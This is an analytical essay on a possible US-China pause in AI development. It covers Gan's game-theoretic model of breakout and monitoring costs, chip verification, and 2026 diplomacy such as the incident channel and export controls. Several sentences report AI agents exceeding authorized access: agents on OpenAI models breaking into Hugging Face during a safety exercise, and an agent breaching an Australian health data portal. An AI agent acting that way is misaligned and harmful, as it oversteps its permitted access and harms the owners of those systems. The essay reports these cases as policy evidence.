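Two rivals that agree to pause AI development have to monitor each other. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring such a pause would need and how long both sides would be willing to pay for it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to test proposals such as Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. In the main example, the pause stops being worth its cost after about 19 months.

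### How the follower catches up

One country, the leader, starts six months ahead of the other, the follower. Both stop making their AI more capable at about the point where it can automate machine learning engineering, but continue their safety research. The danger is a breakout, in which one country secretly keeps making its AI more capable.

A follower that breaks out advances in two ways. It does its own research, at speed *a*, and it absorbs ideas that spread from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month, so the follower gains on the leader at a speed of *a* + *δG*. The second part shrinks as the gap does, which makes the last stretch slow. If *a* stays constant, the follower draws level after

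(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

In the main example, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, and the follower needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead. The response window for a breakout by the follower is this catch-up time minus any time the leader takes to restart its own program.

The window shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep building data centers and that their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret program that begins later can use more of it. By month 24, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months, although the visible gap between the two countries is the same as on the first day.

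### What each outcome is worth

Gan gives survival a value of 1 to each country and strategic control a further 4. The two countries share control equally unless one of them succeeds in a breakout and takes all of it. A catastrophe destroys both values. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for country A | Chance of catastrophe | Value if A survives | Cost | Payoff |
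|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A breaks out unanswered | 20% | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A waits while B advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

These are the payoffs used earlier to illustrate relative gains. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each side than a race. Of that, 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs.

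### The price of deterrence

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that it would expose a breakout in progress. From this the main result follows in four steps:

1. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if it escapes discovery for the length of the response window. If its rival discovers the breakout in time and restarts, it gets 1.0. Complying is worth 2.5, so a breakout does not pay if the chance of discovery is at least 32 percent.
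2. The chance of discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). It reaches 32 percent when *m* is about 0.383 ÷ *w*.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, so deterrence costs each of them about 10.3 ÷ *w*.
4. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. The window must therefore be at least 6.89 months.

In the model, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either side gains from the pause.

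| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of deterrence to each side | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

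If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough and cooperation would hold until month 31.8. A breakout begun after that could not succeed before the example's pause ended on schedule at month 36. If monitoring cost twice as much, the window would have to be 13.8 months, which is longer than it ever gets, and no agreement could start. The result also depends on how quickly the leader could restart its program. If it needed two months, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

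The treaty can also make the pause last longer. Suppose both countries must do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors also check this. Gan estimates that this could lower the risk under a joint pause from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. The pause would then be worth more to both sides and hold until month 25.5.

A 32 percent chance of discovery deters a government that weighs the odds as Gan's countries do, but a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Someone who raises the security version of the sovereignty objection might want that chance of success below 10 percent. At the start of the pause, this would require about 0.19 discoveries a month, which would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains by cooperating.

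Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, in which neither country can do better by changing course alone. If its rival cheats, a country with the minimum monitoring can expect a payoff of about 0.73 from pausing and 1.0 from racing, before paying for inspections. Two governments could therefore sign a treaty that both would gain by keeping, and still break it because each expected the other to.

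### When the threat to restart is empty

The only punishment in the model for breaking the pause is that the other country resumes development. This threat works only if that country would rather race than wait. In the main example it would, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. Resuming development wins back half of the control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the 40 percent risk, but adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 in extra danger to survival.

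With the other numbers unchanged, the threat would fail once the risk from a race passed about 53 percent, because a country would then rather wait. This threshold quantifies the earlier worry about governments that sign out of real fear of AI.

Gan tests this with risks taken from a simulation of AI development, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The threat is not credible at first. It becomes credible after 6.1 months, as safety research makes a race more survivable, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately. The main example falls between these cases, and its 19-month figure depends heavily on that.

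### Rivals that are nearly equal

Gan keeps the lead at six months and varies how the follower keeps up. The lead gives less protection against a follower that relies on its own research, because that research does not diminish as the gap closes.

| Share of the follower's early progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Cooperation holds until month |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
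| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0%, with the leader's computing power | 4.4 | Cannot start |

Halving the price of monitoring would let even the last pair begin, since they would then need a window of only 3.45 months.

If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. The outcome then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can start. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, cooperation holds until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, cooperation holds until month 22.8.

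Unequal prospects can also shorten the pause. If both sides expected the leader to win 55 percent of the control in a race, the follower would gain less from cooperating and have more reason to cheat, so cooperation would end at month 10.8.

### Caring about rank and caring about control

In Gan's model, governments care only about their own payoffs. The next two calculations, which are not in the paper, apply its formulas to governments that also care about rank and to governments that simply value control more.

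For rank, let each side subtract *r* times its rival's payoff, as in the earlier discussion of relative gains, and count the rival's monitoring bill as part of that payoff. As before, the gain from a joint pause is then 1.5(1 − *r*), and a breakout becomes more tempting. The burden of monitoring falls in the same proportion as the gain, because each side takes some comfort from the other's bill, so the most they will pay for is still about 0.056 discoveries a month. The window needed is

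18 × ln[(2.2 + 0.4*r*) ÷ (1.5(1 − *r*))] months.

For control, keep *r* at zero and raise *Z*, the value of control, from 4 to 8 or 16.

| Change to the main example | Gain from a joint pause | Window needed (months) | Cooperation holds until about month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 6.9 | 19 |
| *r* = 0.1 | 1.35 | 9.1 | 10 |
| *r* = 0.2 | 1.2 | 11.6 | 1.5 |
| *Z* = 8 | 2.1 | 8.9 | 11 |
| *Z* = 16 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 17 |

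(The new dates are interpolated from Gan's catch-up times.)

If *r* is above about 0.22, the window needed exceeds 12 months and no agreement can start, so even a fairly mild concern for rank rules out the pause. The limit would fall to about 0.15 if governments ignored the rival's monitoring costs.

A high value on control is a much smaller obstacle to an agreement. It makes a breakout more tempting, but a country can enjoy control only if it survives, so a pause that lowers the risk of catastrophe also becomes more valuable. Both sides will then pay for more monitoring. With the other numbers unchanged, the window needed peaks at about 8.9 months when *Z* is near 8 and falls as *Z* rises further, so no value of control rules out an agreement by itself.

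Concern for rank has no such limit, because it removes the shared gain. An official who says the country must win the AI race might hold either view, and the prospects for a pause depend heavily on which one the official holds.

### How large the lead is

The six-month lead comes from the AI Futures Project, which proposed a range of four to eight months. Measurements of American and Chinese models mostly fall in or near that range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. It judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

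According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap. It placed the leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

Researchers also disagree about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI finds a widening gap, while the independent Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the race as nearly level. By mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US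 models by a wide margin* reports a large American lead in offensive hacking, which matters more to a military than most benchmarks do. In the latest warning, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

Six months is therefore a reasonable guess for the gap between the two countries' released models. The gap between their unreleased models could be larger or smaller, and so could the gap in the 2030s, when Plan A's pause would begin.

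The lead matters less than how the follower keeps up, and the main example seems to underestimate the follower's own research. It implies that this research produces only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite data that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, about 6 percent as many as everyone else has. In Gan's model, a follower with roughly 7 percent of the leader's computing power corresponds to the second row of the table on near equals, where cooperation ends at month 8. The comparison is rough, since chips vary in quality and no country devotes all its chips to one program. It still suggests that 19 months of cooperation is too high an estimate for the United States and China, even if the six-month lead is right.

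The crackdown on distillation could give the leader more time or less. In September three US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, which in Gan's terms is diffusion. Halving the rate of diffusion, with nothing else changed, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. But if China learned to keep pace without American models, it would be the kind of follower that leaves the leader less time.

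### What the model leaves out

The payoffs are invented, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Gan also says that the dates follow from the chosen inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The useful result is the direction of each effect. The window shrinks as computing power grows in every variation that Gan tries, while the date ranges from month 31.8 to never.

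The monitoring price of 27 covers money and effort but not the exposure of a country's defenses, which was Coe and Vaynman's concern. Adding a security cost to the price is a simple way to include that exposure. No agreement can start once the total passes 47, so a security cost just over 20, about three-quarters of the original price, would prevent the pause.

The model has only two countries, so no outside developer can overtake both while they wait. Its inspectors never raise a false alarm, and everyone believes their reports. Under the Ceiling Treaty, by contrast, a party might dispute the inspectors' finding, and a three-month dispute would use up much of the response window.

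Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In the main calibration, if a follower broke out of the pause on the first day and the leader did not respond for 36 months, the follower would overtake the paused leader. The leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only that milestone matters, such a breakout gains the follower little and the leader has less to fear. Being overtaken matters if the follower could use a temporary lead, for instance to disable the leader's data centers.

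### Whether anyone could do the monitoring

In the baseline, deterrence requires catching only a third of secret programs within a year, which sounds achievable. Recent studies give fairly optimistic assessments of the parts of this task that involve known chips, but much less optimistic ones of the parts that involve hidden chips.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) concluded that countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, given enough political will and access to data centers. Inspectors could begin by counting chips and installing cameras, but most of the less intrusive methods, such as secure processors that report what a chip is doing, still needed years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey, also rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it is labor-intensive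 and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The survey cites a judgment that the strictest level of auditing, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing prohibited use of known chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that a country has hidden. They think the first two are manageable, because inspectors can have a known data center switched off as a last resort, and the narrow supply chain described earlier makes new chips easy to track.

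Hidden chips are the weak point. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually identify it because its cooling plant is unusually large for the building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. With 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container. The detection threshold of 10,000 chips rests on a single study and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is trying to hide its chips, sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them cannot be ruled out.

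That range is worrying because a hidden site could be large enough to train a frontier model, which Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. States might also build in less obvious places, such as underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easily such sites could be found.

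Gan's model leaves out one benefit of good chip tracking. In the model, a secret program benefits from the country's growing stock of computing power. If inspectors could track every known and new chip, a cheating country could secretly use only the chips it had hidden before the treaty began, and that stock would not grow. The window would then shrink more slowly, or not at all.

Better algorithms could undo this advantage. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a fixed stock of hidden chips would double in effective power about every seven and a half months, close to the six months Gan assumes for a growing stock. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. A lasting pause would therefore also require limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, several aimed at covert projects, but it ranks them by informal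 judgment rather than trials.

Gan's pause makes all this harder because it would start when both countries already have AI that can automate machine learning engineering. Barnett argues that governments should stop before that point, because such a system can speed up research while running on a few chips, and no one can prove that every copy is gone. Inspectors would then have to monitor how each country uses its AI as well as what it trains, so they would have to inspect far more sites, and more intrusively.

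Gan's result depends most on the cost of achieving a given chance of discovery, which none of these studies provides. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, but say that these may stop verification before technical limits do. Military data centers are probably the hardest sites to inspect, because they are where a government has the strongest reasons to keep foreigners out and its rival has the strongest reasons to look inside. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under START despite deep distrust, but doubts that today's leaders would agree to the equivalent for AI unless they saw it as the only way to avoid a disastrous race.

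## The United States and China in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risk, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents and, according to the US Treasury secretary, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither accepted any limit on AI development.

Before the new talks, the two governments had held only one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the new talks began, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, and noted that the Geneva channel had not continued after the change of government in Washington.

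### What the two governments agreed

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, he and Xi agreed there to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government then published its own account of the results. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight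 outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists the same two items but uses the term AI. When asked about the new term, China's foreign ministry said it respects the American wording, according to Mint.

Both accounts describe a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. On trade, reciprocity meant that each side would give better tariff treatment to $30 billion of the other's goods. The AI items include no promise by either government to hold back in return for the other's restraint.

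Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two leaders did issue a written declaration on nuclear weapons with President Putin in Shenzhen, which repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

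On November 20, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Result | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Decision to start a dialogue on AI | Later accounts of the visit |
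| September, Washington | Dialogue and incident channel | Published accounts from both governments |
| November 19, Shenzhen | Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent's interview |
| November 20, Washington | Plan for "joint guardrails" | Trump's press conference |

The two leaders are expected to meet again in December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. Any result on AI there will probably be another deal between the two. Igor Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's wider agenda. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

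### What the agreements leave out

Unlike the Ceiling Treaty, the 2026 agreements contain no limit, no inspectors and no duty to halt training. In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the incident channel, or what each side would tell the other. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel was still not working in mid-November, and the two governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials.

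Two analysts interviewed by VOA would set different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects a notice whenever an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

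Recent incidents show how much the choice of threshold matters. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A similar breach of a Chinese portal would require a call under Triolo's threshold but perhaps not under Chan's. The Australian breach is also a small example of the first premise in the argument for mutual restraint, that one country's AI can harm people in another.

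Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an accident that a laboratory has not disclosed. A warning can reveal how capable a system is and where its safeguards failed, so the channel has a mild form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found with arms inspections. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

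The military understanding is just as loose. In the interview, Bessent first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", but later mentioned it only for the launch of a "major military operation". Under the later wording, an officer could approve an operation and leave the choice of every target to software. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump more generally that AI should remain "under human control".

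By the measure of Downs and colleagues, this agreement looks shallow, because neither country seems to want a machine to start a war by itself. It could become more demanding as weapons get faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has tried to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that without defined limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. In September the US secretary of war announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Human involvement in a decision provides little safety if an officer approves the machine's recommendation in two seconds.

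### Washington's position

Trump's public position changed between the two summits. On September 24 he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). After Shenzhen, he spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026). Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* also quotes him summarizing the race as "whoever wins SI wins".

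The administration has consistently objected to global rules. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set out the American version of the sovereignty objection in his speeches. After the September summit, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Trump condemned "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, yet a day later he announced the joint guardrails, which he said would be for "the two of us".

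The administration evidently distinguishes between rules it negotiates with one rival and rules made by an international body. This makes sense if its main concern is authority, because a deal between two governments need not give an outside body the final decision. It is less satisfactory for voters, because a bargain between two presidents could bind Americans as firmly as a treaty with fifty parties, and Congress might have less say in it.

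Bessent wants both reciprocity with China and a continued American lead. In a speech on November 10, he called for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity" and said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead". He argued that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defense. His claim about Chinese models is exaggerated, since agents built on OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

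His argument still leaves more room for a shared limit than Trump's slogan seems to. If the United States needs its lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models, it would need that lead less under a limit that reliably restrained those models. Trump's slogan could express a wish to outrank China whatever the danger, or only a high value placed on control. The earlier calculations from Gan's model suggest that a pause could hold much more easily under the second attitude than under the first.

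### Beijing's position

Xi has sounded more willing to accept rules. In Washington he said that the two countries have "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). But he did not offer limits on Chinese laboratories. Almost any government could also claim to meet the standard of "human control", since it does not specify which systems a developer may build or who would check them.

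China's position on sovereignty differs from the American one mainly in its attitude to international bodies. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for respect for national sovereignty and said that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. China's call at the Security Council for global governance by consensus is part of the same policy.

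These positions are consistent. An organization that acts by consensus cannot overrule China, so joining one would take little authority from Beijing and would give it influence over rules that other states follow. A joint inspectorate with access to Chinese data centers would be much harder for China to accept, and these proposals do not commit it to one.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side has expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. This concern is unusual for a government that generally tells others to stay out of its internal affairs, but it makes sense if an American accident could harm people in China.

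Chinese scholars have mostly recommended small steps. One at Tsinghua University, whose views the newsletter aisafetychina summarizes, calls a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and prefers narrow work such as joint exercises and exchanges on safety testing. She also warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The economist Cui Fan told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent's remarks support that reading. Beijing could see such an arrangement as a request to help preserve American leadership.

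### What the chip controls are for

The United States tightened its technology restrictions in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. On November 15 the State Department announced that it and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The best chip China may buy under license is the H200, from the second tier of Nvidia's AI chips.

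Beijing objected to the declaration but did not call off the summit. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on November 16 that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. China has responded to the controls more practically by buying less. According to Fudan University, Trump said in May that China had not approved purchases of the H200 because "they want to develop their own". In November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China and guessed that it was still many years behind in chips.

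An export control puts pressure on a country to join a regime only if the control ends when the country accepts the regime's rules. Suppose that advanced chips are worth *v* to China, and that it would lose *c* by accepting a limit on AI risk, after allowing for the safety it gains. If the United States would sell China the chips only once it accepted the limit, China would benefit from accepting whenever *v* is greater than *c*. But the United States has made no such offer, so under the present controls China would lose *c* by accepting and still not get the chips.

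The controls therefore serve mainly to keep the United States ahead, which is how American officials describe them. Trump said in November that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would accept selling none. He did not suggest that he would allow more sales if Chinese laboratories became safer.

Washington could still offer to relax the controls in exchange for shared limits. China criticizes the controls, so they presumably hurt it, and if Bessent is right about how far behind China is, *v* may stay high for some years. But *v* will fall as Chinese companies improve, which Trump acknowledged when he said that if the United States would not sell chips, "they'll make them themselves". Relative gains would also be a problem, although limiting sales to monitored data centers might reduce it.

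The controls could also unintentionally help a pause because, as in Gan's model, a follower with less computing power catches up more slowly. The new rules on rented computing may require providers to learn more about who their customers are, and inspectors under any treaty would need the same information. But China would be harder to monitor through foreign suppliers if it built its whole supply chain at home.

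### Pacing and deterrence

People outside the two governments have gone further than either government. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and pledged that his company would match that commitment.

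The exchange resembles President Bush's successful offer on tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, because one side took a step it could accept taking alone and invited others to follow. It has the same weakness, since admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model would be, and no Chinese company took part.

ThePrint reports that employees of leading American laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also called for "pacing the frontier" to manage the global risks of advanced AI. Their letter of that name matters because they would have to carry out a slowdown, and many of them presumably have a financial interest in faster growth. But the employees cannot promise Chinese restraint, which people who raise the security version of the sovereignty objection demand.

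Some elected politicians also want a pause. Kratsios would leave AI regulation to legislators, and one of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. If Congress did so by ordinary law, nobody could complain that foreigners had made the decision, but American voters would still face the risk from China.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state close to AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its project, first with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, if those fail, perhaps with strikes on data centers. If each great power expects this, none gains by trying to achieve dominance.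 They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

A government that rejected inspectors as an intrusion on its sovereignty and relied on deterrence instead would be accepting a greater intrusion. Deterrence needs no treaty or joint inspectorate, but it would let a foreign government decide that a project on another state's territory had gone too far, and act without consulting anyone. The target would have no vote on the limit and no procedure for disputing the estimate. In Krasner's classification this is coercion, whereas the Ceiling Treaty might be a contract.

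The strategy also depends on accurate knowledge of the rival's program, which is difficult to get when data centers are hidden. A mistaken strike on a nuclear power could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Still, the possibility of sabotage gives both governments a reason to negotiate, since agreed inspections would be safer than relying on their intelligence services' guesses.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects little from negotiation at present. According to VOA, he said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which fits Fearon's account of why states hold out. McGuire still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks. A speaker named Edelman is similarly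 guarded in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), basing the dialogue on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

### Restraint and standing

Neither government has publicly offered conditional restraint, and the promised guardrails do not yet include any limit. Trump came close to the opposite in his September message, when he treated China's supposed wish to leave AI alone as support for doing the same. His later remark that "we both want regulations" is more promising because it at least makes China's agreement part of the reason to act.

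The reply that mutual restraint increases control has had some influence on a smaller scale. Each government now accepts that it needs information from the other to protect its own people from accidents, and that it can get it by promising to share its own. The incident channel would give both a little influence with almost no loss of autonomy. Neither has complained that such a promise reduces its independence, so in practice both accept the principle of the *Wimbledon* judgment for modest commitments.

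International standing seems to matter less, especially in Washington. The United States has left many international bodies and refused to let the UN or the G20 govern AI, with no visible effect on its AI policy. Trump turned toward guardrails while he faced technology outages at home, which led him to replace the White House cyber director. Voters from both parties had also already shown opposition to unchecked data center growth. Those pressures explain the change at least as well as concern for America's reputation abroad. But the supply chain declaration suggests that Washington values membership in groups it leads.

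China tries harder than the United States to appear a responsible member of international society. It complains about exclusive groupings and proposes bodies open to all. So far it has had to give up little to do this, because nobody has asked it to halt a training run to protect its reputation.

The incident channel could eventually give both governments a standing they would want to protect. If either government learned that the other had concealed a serious accident, it would have less reason to believe the other's next reassurance and might stop sharing its own warnings. This penalty would be modest, but either government could impose it without an international body or a trade ban.
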